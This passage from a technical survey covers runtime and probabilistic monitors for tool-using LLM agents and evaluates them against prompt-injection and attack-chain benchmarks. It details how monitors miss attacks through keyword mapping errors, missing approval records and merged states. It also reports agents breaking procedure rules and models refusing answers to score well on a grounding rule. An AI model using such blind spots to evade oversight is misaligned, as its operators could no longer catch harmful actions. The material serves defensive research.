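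| Erasure | If an earlier event asks for the deletion of a person's data, this event does not disclose that person's identifier. |

In MonPoly's notation, a violation of the erasure principle is `mentions(s) AND ONCE erasure(s)`, where `s` is the person.

If a customer writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday, just sign me up", C-Trace records the message as a `UserMsg`, not a `Consent`, because only the application's own consent mechanism, such as a tick box, can create a `Consent` event. If the agent then calls `send_marketing_email`, the call violates the consent principle. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, applies the same rule to the agent's own words, so a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

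The consent condition doesn't specify who consented, so it works only if each trace concerns a single customer. It also doesn't account for withdrawal, so one recorded consent to marketing covers every later marketing email in the trace.

After checking an event, C-Trace forwards it, redacts it or blocks it. For example, if a call to look up an order includes an unnecessary date of birth, a redaction rule can remove the date, and C-Trace then checks the event again. C-Trace keeps blocked events in an audit trace for reviewers but leaves them out of the accepted trace that the predicates use for later decisions.

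Ferrando explains why blocked attempts should be kept separate from actions that took place. Suppose a monitor checks the property "the agent never requests an unapproved refund" on a trace that includes blocked attempts. One such attempt violates the property permanently, so software that blocks calls whenever the verdict is "violated" will also block every approved refund that follows. To avoid this, the software should compare each new request with the actions that took place, while the audit trace keeps the attempt.

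Kahani and colleagues implemented the predicates in Python for use during the run, in the rule language Rego for auditors, and in metric first-order temporal logic for MonPoly. The Python and MonPoly versions reported the same violations on all 400 traces compared, and the Python and Rego versions did so on all 720. This is good evidence that the three versions implement the same rules. But they all use the same annotations, so if the pattern search misses a date of birth, all three miss it.

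To check whether the rules match the law, the researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent.

### What extraction errors cost

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank, all running on GPT-4o mini with instructions not to refuse requests. Each agent went through 400 attack dialogues and 100 harmless ones. Without a monitor, attempts to bypass consent succeeded every time against the shop and bank agents. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in single messages, stopped almost none of these attempts because it doesn't track who has consented to what.

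With perfect extraction, C-Trace reduced attack success to 0% and raised no false alarms. The 0% follows from the design of the test, as Kahani and colleagues acknowledge, since a monitor with correct annotations and correct rules detects every violation in the trace. The more informative test added errors. The researchers deleted each data category from the monitor's view of an event with a fixed probability, and separately added wrong categories to harmless dialogues. The table gives the worst result among the four agents:

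| Error rate | Consent attacks that succeed | Minimisation | Erasure | Purpose | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 0% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 54% |

With 10% errors, attack success stayed at or below 12% and false positives at or below 16%. The zeros for purpose limitation don't show that this predicate is robust, because the researchers left the purpose annotations intact.

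Real errors are also less evenly spread than random deletions. A pattern that doesn't cover one country's identity numbers will miss all of them, and an attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly. The main drawbacks of the conversion are therefore errors and the work of writing patterns and purpose tables for each application. Evaluating the predicates takes a median of only 1.8 microseconds per event.

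### Replaying recorded attacks

C-Trace's rules refer to purposes that each company must declare. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well five general rules work on runs that other researchers had recorded. Most of the runs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails, web pages and other material an agent reads. Its four task suites cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. They also used 483 attack chains from the STAC benchmark, in which each call looks harmless but the sequence leads to a harmful last step.

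Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings or operating devices. A program classifies each tool call by keywords in the tool's name. One STAC chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The program drops the first two and turns the others into `approval(395)` and `destructive(395)`, where 395 is the chain's number. MonPoly finds an approval before the deletion and reports no violation.

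This example also shows that the evidence for an approval can be weak. The agent itself called `confirm_for_deletion`, and one can't tell from the name whether a human answered. The approval also counts for the whole chain, whatever the agent deletes.

MonPoly flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same chains, so a bug in MonPoly probably did not cause the misses. However, STAC contains no harmless chains, and a rule that flagged every call would have scored 100%.

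AgentDojo allows a fairer test because it includes harmless runs, so the researchers could also measure the benign firing rate, counting every run on which at least one rule fired. For agents running on GPT-4o, the results were:

| AgentDojo suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
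| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

In banking, the rules flagged nearly every attack but also most of the legitimate work, because a banking agent's job is to move money. Travel tasks involve few payments or messages to outsiders, so the rules rarely flagged either attacks or legitimate work. The average of 29.3% is therefore a poor guide to what a particular company should expect. It is also imprecise because it comes from only 123 harmless runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%.

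Even the average false-alarm rate would be too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a successful attack. Out of 10,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so about 98% of the alarms would be false. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

The alarm came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7% it came only at that call, and in 29.9% there was no alarm. An alarm at the last call is still early enough if the software checks each call before executing it. In the STAC data, the alarm came at the last step in 61.5% of all chains and earlier in 11.8%. Late alarms are expected when the earlier steps look harmless.

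The team also tried R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records, where the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. They attribute the low detection rate to harm in the content of a text, such as bad advice, which a check of tool calls cannot assess. This explains only part of the result, because *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that deterministic rules detected 87% of the unsafe R-Judge records, with 97% of the alarms correct. Those rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks, so they may do less well elsewhere, but they show that such checks can detect far more than the five general rules did.

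### Temporal rules without a history

The rule for destructive actions reports a violation when this formula is true:

destructive(a) ∧ ¬⧫ approved(a)

The formula is true when the agent performs a destructive action that nobody approved earlier. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the approval condition is always true and the formula reduces to "destructive(a)". A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts without temporal logic, and the study can't show how well such rules perform when approvals exist.

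Better text analysis would not recover the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes. STAC has several user messages per chain, but Kekatos and colleagues found permission in them before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. The rules of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, require the agent to ask before changing anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

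None of the three attack benchmarks records event times either, so the researchers wrote artificial logs to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". MonPoly evaluated these logs correctly, which confirms that it handles time limits but not that such limits catch attacks.

Some history is available in the form of earlier tool results. In the banking tasks, an attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of an email, while a regular supplier's number also appears in the list of past transactions. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the payment rule to fire only when the agent pays somebody who is not in those records:

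transfer(p) ∧ ¬⧫ known_payee(p)

By itself, the original payment rule flagged 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and 44% of the harmless runs. The new version flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. The drop in false alarms is only five runs out of 25, but across 700 harmless banking runs from all the benchmark's models, the new rule raised 75 fewer alarms. It could not add new alarms, because it fires only where the old one did.

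*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* takes this idea further. Its monitor blocks an action if the target came from a tool result, the user did not name it, and it is not on the task's list of legitimate targets. In recorded GPT-4o runs with AgentDojo's main attack, this would have cut attack success from 47.7% to 11.1% and lowered completion of harmless tasks only from 72.6% to 71.8%. These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary use, since the list of legitimate targets comes partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. They still suggest that much of the firing on harmless behavior in the five-rule study came from rules that ignored where a value came from.

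### Errors in the event mapping

Errors in the keyword search also affected the results. The keywords for approvals originally included `ack`, to find tools that acknowledge something, but it also matched the end of "slack" in `invite_user_to_slack`. This made 595 calls in the Slack suite count as approvals, and each one kept the rules from firing for the rest of its run. The keyword `transaction` had the opposite effect, because it classified `get_most_recent_transactions`, which only reads data, as a payment.

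| Mapping | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original keywords | 61.6% | 31.7% |
| Without the false approvals | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| Also without the false payments | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| With 54 tools classified by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% |

The last row comes from a separate check in which the researchers classified 54 tool names by hand, without looking at the effect on detection. The corrected keywords gave the same classification for 47 of the names. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that their published mapping is not an optimistic choice, because the rules would have detected more attacks with the hand-made classification. But that classification would also have raised the benign firing rate by half. With the published mapping, the rules are 2.4 times as likely to fire on a successful attack as on a harmless run, compared with 1.8 times for the hand-made classification.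 The published mapping therefore makes the rules look better at distinguishing successful attacks from harmless runs than they are.

### A schema with twelve fields

To make history-dependent rules testable, Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | What they help a monitor check |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | time limits |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` | who did what, to what and for whom |
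| `approval_id`, `session_id` | which approval an action relies on, and which session it belongs to |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | what the action changed |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | where a value came from, and whether that origin is trustworthy |

Current attack benchmarks record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. They do not record times, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains.

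The refund agent's metamodel already covers the time, the tool, the order and the link from an approval to a request. It could usefully adopt the actor and session fields from this schema, which would help connect refunds of the same order across different conversations. The schema has no separate fields for the policy version or for amounts, although the researchers themselves want approvals to apply to an exact amount. An extra field also can't help if the agent never asks for approval. However complete the fields are, a monitor's reliability is limited by the integrity of its trace.

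### Rules for particular procedures and skills

AgentLTL and VIGIL both use task-specific rules but obtain them differently. In AgentLTL, people write the rules directly in terms of the agent's tools. For instance, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to eventually cite something after every search, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Rules can also refer to data. To check that the agent closes every file it opens, AgentLTL collects the file names from the trace and tests the rule for each one.

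Each rule has a weight, and the result is a compliance score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (total weight of violated rules / total weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the agent breaks the second, the score is 0.7. A single score is convenient for comparing models, but an average can hide a serious violation. An agent that pays a refund without approval and does everything else correctly may still score 0.9, so rules like this need their own verdicts.

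Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure with artificial arithmetic tools. In one setting, AgentLTL blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised the average score for five of the models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which had done well without enforcement. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three models scored lower in this setting than with no enforcement, because they lost the chance to recover.

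The researchers also used the score as the main part of the reward when training a small model. On two kinds of procedure absent from its training, the model's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. The rise in correct answers is the stronger evidence, since the model was trained to maximise the score.

Another of their rules requires every file name, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool result. A refusal to answer satisfies this rule because it contains none of these. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the improvement on this rule came from refusals in the larger models.

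Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, start from rules that already exist in plain English. Many agents use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, and whose documentation often contains requirements such as "check the software version before deploying". VIGIL turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status (success or failure) and a shortened output. A language model then translates the documentation into formal rules, using only actions and argument names that occur in the run. Most rules take one of six forms:

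- an action never happens;
- an action happens only after another;
- an action is followed by another;
- an action is followed by another within a certain number of events;
- a problem is resolved by the end of the run;
- after one action, a second is forbidden until a third has happened.

The refund rule would be an example of the second form:

prec(a ∈ {refund} ∧ orderNo = x, a ∈ {approve} ∧ orderNo = x)

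The repeated x means that both events must concern the same order. VIGIL represents the sequence of events but not their times, so the shop couldn't add its limit of 600 seconds. VIGIL checks a rule without using the language model. It passes the rule and the recorded facts to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If they can't, the run breaks the rule, and the solver's output identifies the event responsible.

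On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations (95.8% recall) and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs (10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%). Its precision was 89.6%. A language model that read the whole trace and gave its own verdict detected 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. The selection of runs probably favoured VIGIL, because Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace. This excluded violations that a trace monitor cannot detect.

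In one of the three violations that VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace contained only one event, the call to the script. A translation error caused one of the false alarms. The documentation restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the formal rule omitted "bulk" and fired when the agent moved a single appointment.

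Accurate detection depended on argument values. When Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts these values from commands and scripts, recall fell by 31.9 percentage points to 63.9%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 16.2%.

The team then ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for external programs. It raised 44 alarms, and the team confirmed 34 of them. In one case, an agent continued to deploy software after a version check failed, although the documentation required it to stop. Nobody labelled the runs without alarms, so the number of missed violations is unknown.

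VIGIL takes 4.38 seconds per trace on average, including 4.05 seconds to translate the skill's rules and 0.27 seconds to run the solver. A company could translate each skill's rules once and reuse the result, which would also let someone review the rules before they block anything.

### How to judge such a monitor

The published figures are hard to compare because the studies use different runs, rules and definitions of success. A team choosing or building a monitor has to measure it on its own agent, in four steps.

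**Audit the fields.** Ferrando gives an exact test of whether a trace contains enough information for a property. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives of a run τ, and b(τ) the correct verdict. The information is sufficient if, for all possible runs τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

To audit the monitor's input, the team looks for two runs that give the monitor the same input but need different verdicts. For example, if approval records omit the order number, "approve 17, refund 18" and "approve 18, refund 18" look the same, so no monitor can judge both correctly. The team has to repeat the audit whenever it changes which events reach the monitor, because even dropping unimportant events can make an old approval look recent under a rule such as "approved within the last six events".

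The audit should also count how often each field has a value in real runs. When a value is missing, the monitor should report "undecided", and the team has to choose whether to block the action. Blocking is safer but can prevent harmless tasks from being completed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a monitor on email, document and purchasing tasks. When part of the record was missing, blocking undecided actions reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

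**Measure mapping errors.** Somebody should label a sample of messages and calls by hand, without knowing the monitor's verdicts, and compare the labels with the automatic ones. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because the direction of an error determines its effect:

| Error in the mapping | Likely effect on the refund rule |
|---|---|
| misses an approval | false alarm |
| invents an approval | missed violation |
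| misses a refund | missed violation |
| invents a refund | false alarm |

The sample should reflect how often the agent uses each tool, since one misclassified name can affect hundreds of calls, as `ack` did. Running the monitor on both versions of the sample then shows how many verdicts the errors change.

**The team should report detection and benign firing rates together.** Either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse, so both must come from the same version of the monitor, with the same rules and settings. The harmless runs must include the actions that the rules restrict. A refund rule can't fire on a conversation about opening hours, so adding a thousand such conversations would make the benign firing rate misleadingly low. The team should also report each kind of task separately, given the gap between banking and travel. To be 95% confident that the benign firing rate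 is below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent harmless runs without an alarm, more than twice as many as AgentDojo provided for GPT-4o.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how early a monitor raises an alarm. Let r be the step at which the violation begins and d the step of the first alarm. The early intervention rate is the share of detected violations whose first alarm comes at step r or up to three steps later (r ≤ d ≤ r + 3). The intervention gap is the average of d − r. An alarm before r doesn't count as early intervention, because nothing has gone wrong yet. This rule suits a monitor that detects violations, but not a predictor such as SMARLA.

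Felicia and colleagues tested 847 text patterns on runs of coding agents. The patterns raised an alarm on 86% of the runs with a violation, but their early intervention rate was only 23%, about the same as for alarms at random steps. More than three quarters of the alarms came before the violation, on harmless code. Some of the alarms that Kekatos and colleagues counted as coming before the last harmful call may also have been raised on harmless actions, since their rules also fire on legitimate payments and messages.

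A three-step delay is too long for a refund, because the money has left the account after the first step. The shop should count an alarm as timely only if it stops the refund, so the monitor must finish its check before the software executes the call. The average gap can also mislead, because an alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero. It is more useful to report how many alarms came before, at and after the violating call, and how many violations caused no alarm.

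## Estimating a probabilistic model from traces and checking it

An operator can calculate a violation rate from a monitor's verdicts on a thousand runs, but needs a model of the agent's general behavior to predict how a half-finished run will probably end, or how the agent would do if it chose its tools differently. Several research groups estimate such a model from recorded runs and use a model checker to calculate probabilities from it. These probabilities are forecasts rather than verdicts, and they are wrong if the model is poor.

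### From tool calls to a Markov decision process

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, calls this approach "dynamic probabilistic assurance". The AgentGuard prototype observes a language-model agent from outside and works in four steps:

1. A trace monitor turns each tool call into a transition, which consists of the state before the call, the action and the state after it. Developers define the states and actions in a configuration file and add a logging call to the agent's code.
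2. A learner counts the transitions and keeps updating a Markov decision process.
3. The model checker Storm calculates probabilities from the current model.
4. A dashboard displays them, and can raise an alert or trigger an automatic response when a value crosses a threshold.

Storm answers questions written in a probabilistic temporal logic. For example, `Pmax=? [F "success"]` asks for the highest probability of eventually reaching success. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools and passes through states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Besides the probability of a fix, AgentGuard can calculate the lowest expected number of cycles to completion and the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix. The paper shows that the parts work together but does not measure how accurate the forecasts are.

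### A coding agent with two tools

Suppose a coding agent can run the tests or commit its change. A commit ends the run, in "success" if the change works and in "failure" if it breaks something. The log contains these transitions:

| State | Action | Times seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| edited | `run_test` | 40 | 30 passed, 10 stayed in edited |
| edited | `commit` | 10 | 4 successes, 6 failures |
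| passed | `commit` | 20 | 19 successes, 1 failure |

The estimated probability of each transition is its share of the cases:

P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times the next state was s′. A test run therefore leads to "passed" with probability 30/40 = 0.75, and a commit from "passed" succeeds with probability 19/20 = 0.95.

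Let x be the probability of success from "edited" if the agent always tests before it commits. Each test run either leads to "passed" or puts the agent back where it was:

x = 0.75 · 0.95 + 0.25 · x, so x = 0.7125 / 0.75 = 0.95

Failed tests take time but don't lower x, because in this model the tests eventually pass. An agent that commits without testing succeeds with probability 4/10 = 0.40. Mixed strategies give values in between, so the maximum is 0.95 and the minimum is 0.40.

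These two bounds range over the ways of choosing tools. They are not a confidence interval, and more data would not bring them closer together. The agent in the log tested in 40 of its 50 decisions in "edited". If it continues to do so, its probability of success is

x = 0.8 · (0.7125 + 0.25 · x) + 0.2 · 0.40, so x ≈ 0.81

A Markov chain gives this single figure directly, because its probabilities already include how the agent tends to choose. Koohestani suggests using the maximum probability to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug, but this is too optimistic for an agent that doesn't always choose the best tool. The minimum expected number of cycles is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the agent leaves a loop as soon as it can, even if the agent actually chooses to keep repeating it. The bounds are more useful when the maximum probability of a fix is low, which means that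 the run will probably fail even with the best choices, or when the minimum probability is high, which means that the choice of tool hardly matters.

The table also doesn't show that some runs were unfinished. The agent reached "passed" 30 times but committed only 20 times from there. If every run starts in "edited", the log covers 40 runs, of which 23 succeeded, 7 failed and 10 stopped after the tests had passed. The model treats those ten as if they would have done as well as the others. If stopping there counts as a failure, the success rate is 23/40, or 58%, instead of 81%. The model therefore needs a final state for runs that end without a commit.

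### Learning the states from traces

AgentGuard's developers have to write the mapping from events to states by hand and revise it whenever the tools change. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that learns the mapping. At every tool call, the program stores a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of steps so far and whether the tests have passed. A tree of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions like `testsPassed = true` or `iterations > 5`, then sorts the snapshots, and each leaf becomes one state.

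The program chooses the predicate that reveals most about which tool the agent will call next. It measures this by the information gain:

IG(B, π) = H(A | B) − Σ (|B_b| / |B|) · H(A | B_b)

The predicate π divides the set of snapshots B into B_true and B_false, and the sum runs over these two parts. H(A | B) is the entropy of the next tool call, which measures uncertainty and is zero when the next tool is certain. Of the coding agent's 70 snapshots, 40 are followed by a test and 30 by a commit, so the entropy is 0.99 bits. The predicate `testsPassed = true` separates the 20 snapshots in "passed" from the 50 in "edited". Those in "passed" are all followed by a commit, so their entropy is 0, while the entropy of those in "edited" is 0.72 bits. The information gain is 0.99 − (20/70) · 0 − (50/70) · 0.72 ≈ 0.47 bits. The program splits each part again in the same way until no predicate gains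 more than a set minimum.

TriCEGAR keeps three linked structures:

- the predicate tree, which assigns each snapshot to a state;
- a trie, which stores the recorded runs as a branching tree in which two runs share a branch until they diverge;
- the Markov decision process, with transition probabilities estimated by the frequency formula above.

Each leaf of the predicate tree links one state of the model to the places in the trie where runs reached that state. These links help to find errors in the mapping. If one run went from A to B and another from B to C, the model contains a route from A through B to C, even if no run has taken it. When the model checker reports that such a route leads to failure, the program can look it up in the trie. If the route isn't there, B probably merges two different situations and needs to be split.

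This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It is harder with probabilities, because a high probability of failure may come from many routes combined, and the program has to find the states that contribute most. Koohestani and colleagues left this probabilistic refinement loop for later work. Their prototype builds the first tree and rebuilds it periodically from newer traces.

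They tried the prototype on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 normal traces with random file operations and 1,000 test traces with anomalies, such as extreme lengths, malformed file paths or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. The prototype detected the anomalies in length and ratio but raised many false alarms about the ratio. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some states merge too many situations. The refinement loop, which the prototype lacks, is supposed to correct this.

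The anomaly score may need correcting too. TriCEGAR multiplies the transition probabilities along a run and flags runs with an unusually low product. If the coding agent fails a test, passes the next one and commits successfully, the product is 0.25 · 0.75 · 0.95 ≈ 0.18. If it commits successfully without testing, the product is 0.40, so the run without tests looks more normal, because P(s, a, s′) takes the choice of tool as given. Including how often the agent chooses each tool changes the products to 0.11 and 0.08, and the run without tests becomes the more unusual one. At run time, TriCEGAR compares only stretches of equal length, since longer runs have lower products, but this doesn't account for the choice of tool.

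### Warnings before a violation

Wang and Wei (2025) report more measurements in a version of *ProbGuard* revised for a conference in October 2026. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain before the agent goes into use and does not update it afterwards. Experts define the chain's states using predicates such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". During a run, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes if this is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

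The first test used simulated household tasks and an agent running on GPT-4o mini. On an alarm, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

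Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but left at least 87% of the tasks unfinished. Warning the agent seems the better compromise. It cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks, although one run in seven was still unsafe. With stored probabilities, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on the safe test drives and warned of the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. The average warning time in each scenario ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and was under one second in three of them. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but it is weak evidence of early prediction because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold.

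In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) apply a similar model to office and programming tasks. Each state combines the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From these states they derive five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and they estimate separate transition probabilities for each type of task. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

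A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task from the start, would have done about as well. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of debugging and system administration tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that following the agent's steps works better than knowing the type of task. A fairer test would compare monitors within one type of task that has both safe and unsafe runs.

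### Nineteen successes out of twenty

The coding agent's maximum of 0.95 rests on only 20 commits. A Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, shows how little these establish. For an observed share p in n cases, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 19 of 20, the interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99. The true failure rate after passed tests could plausibly be one in a hundred or nearly one in four. The minimum is even less certain, since 4 successes in 10 give an interval from 0.17 to 0.69. A model checker calculates exactly, but it treats the estimates as if they were exact too.

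In this small example, the interval for one transition is also the interval for the maximum. In larger models, the errors of many transitions combine. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that handles this by resampling. It draws whole runs at random from the log, with replacement, then re-estimates the model and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. In tests on artificial data from seven simulated agent designs, the predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of those in runs not used to estimate the model. However, the simulated agents were Markov chains, which real agents may not be.

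Wang and Wei calculate how many runs they would need to be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. The driving scenarios would need 185 to 1,016 runs. For household tasks, they use a stricter guarantee that also covers transitions absent from the data, which would need 530 to about 100,000 runs. They used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the results above show that the monitor can be useful without these guarantees.

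A monitor can also be designed to bound the alarm's errors instead of the model's. *Learn then Bet* (2026) proves bounds on false alarms and missed failures, using the same runs to train the monitor and to set its threshold. In a test with a small coding agent, stopping runs that seemed likely to fail reduced the text the language model read and wrote by 34%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. This guarantee may be more relevant to an operator who only wants to know when to stop a run.

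### Transitions nobody has seen

In 40 test runs, `run_test` never led directly to "failure", so the model gives this transition a probability of zero, even though a test script could delete the project's files. If the true probability were 7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of never seeing the transition in 40 runs. Resampling doesn't reveal the problem, because it can only repeat what is in the log. TriCEGAR treats unseen transitions as absent by design, which is sensible for spotting anomalies but risky for estimating safety.

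ProbGuard's remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number α to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible:

P(s, s′) = (C(s, s′) + α) / (C(s) + k · α)

Here k is the number of possible transitions from s. The same formula applies to each action in the coding agent's model. With α = 1, and "failure" allowed as a result of `run_test`, a test run leads to "passed" with probability 31/43, leaves the agent in "edited" with probability 11/43, and leads to "failure" with probability 1/43. A commit from "passed" now succeeds with probability 20/22. The maximum falls from 0.95 to (31/32) · (20/22) ≈ 0.88.

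The added count is an assumption, and it can be far too high for rare accidents. In the driving scenarios, where the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, smoothing would have required so much data that Wang and Wei went back to plain frequencies, so those results again treat unseen transitions as impossible. Smoothing also can't account for tools the agent has never used. The coding agent's minimum of 0.40 covers only testing and committing, so it is not the worst case for an agent that could also delete the repository.

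More runs help as well. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, prove that

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

independent runs are enough to see all r transitions at least once with probability 1 − δ, if each occurs in at least a share p of runs. For the coding agent's six observed transitions, with p = 1% and δ = 5%, this means 479 runs instead of 40. Their own program then discards most transitions that occur only once in the data, to remove one-off digressions. A safety monitor should keep them, since a single recorded disaster may be the most important transition in the log. If a running agent makes a transition that the model lacks, the monitor should report that it has no estimate and ask a human.

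### States that merge different situations

Suppose the 20 commits from "passed" were 15 small changes, which all succeeded, and 5 database migrations, of which 4 succeeded. The model gives every commit a 95% chance of success, although the observed rate for migrations is only 80%. TriCEGAR's criterion can't detect this difference. The agent always commits after passing the tests, so the entropy of the next tool is zero and splitting on any predicate gains no information. Choosing predicates by how well they predict the outcome of the run would fix this, and Koohestani and colleagues mention that option in an appendix. But each new state would have less data, which makes its estimate less certain. For 4 successes in 5 migrations, the interval is 0.38 to 0.96.

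Merging states can make a lower risk level appear more dangerous than a higher one. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all types of task, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the "critical" level. Mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. When they used a separate model for each type of task, the chance of a violation rose with the risk level.

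Statistical tests can detect some merged states. In a Markov model, the next step depends only on the current state, so also knowing the previous state should not improve predictions. TraceToChain checks whether it does, and separately compares the predicted and actual times to success. On 15 artificial datasets in which earlier states did matter, the first check rejected the model every time and the second never did, so comparing success times is not enough. Both checks would probably miss the migrations, because the migrations pass through the same states as small changes. Someone who knows the work has to suggest that kind of distinction.

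Cho and colleagues tested how much ProbGuard depends on such knowledge. They rebuilt it for customer-service and coding agents without hand-made predicates, using the agent's latest activity as the state. They measured how often a failing run received a higher risk score than a successful one. ProbGuard averaged 64% on five datasets and their own method averaged 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison isn't neutral, since their method also used details such as message lengths and error rates, but it suggests that much of ProbGuard's success comes from experts who know which situations are dangerous.

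### An agent that has changed

A new language model may write worse code that still passes the tests, and the estimates then no longer describe the current agent. Continuous updating, as in AgentGuard, corrects them only slowly if the program keeps adding to the old counts. For example, if a new version commits ten times from "passed" and succeeds five times, the pooled estimate is 24/30 = 80%, although the new version succeeded in only 50% of its attempts.

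The rule for reinforcement learners, that next-state probabilities stay the same after a policy update, doesn't apply here because the state "passed" and the action `commit` leave out something that affects the result, namely the code the agent wrote. The remedy is to keep separate counts for each policy version. An unannounced change, for example by the language model's provider, can still show up in the results. If commits really succeeded 95% of the time, five or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten commits. If that many fail, the monitor should discard the old estimate and warn somebody.

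Cho and colleagues built one map of which step can follow which from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it fitted each model perfectly. Predictors of failure carried over less well between models. On average, they ranked 88% of pairs correctly when built from the same model's runs and 79% when built from another's. After an update, a team can therefore keep the states as long as the tools and tasks stay the same, but should estimate the probabilities again.

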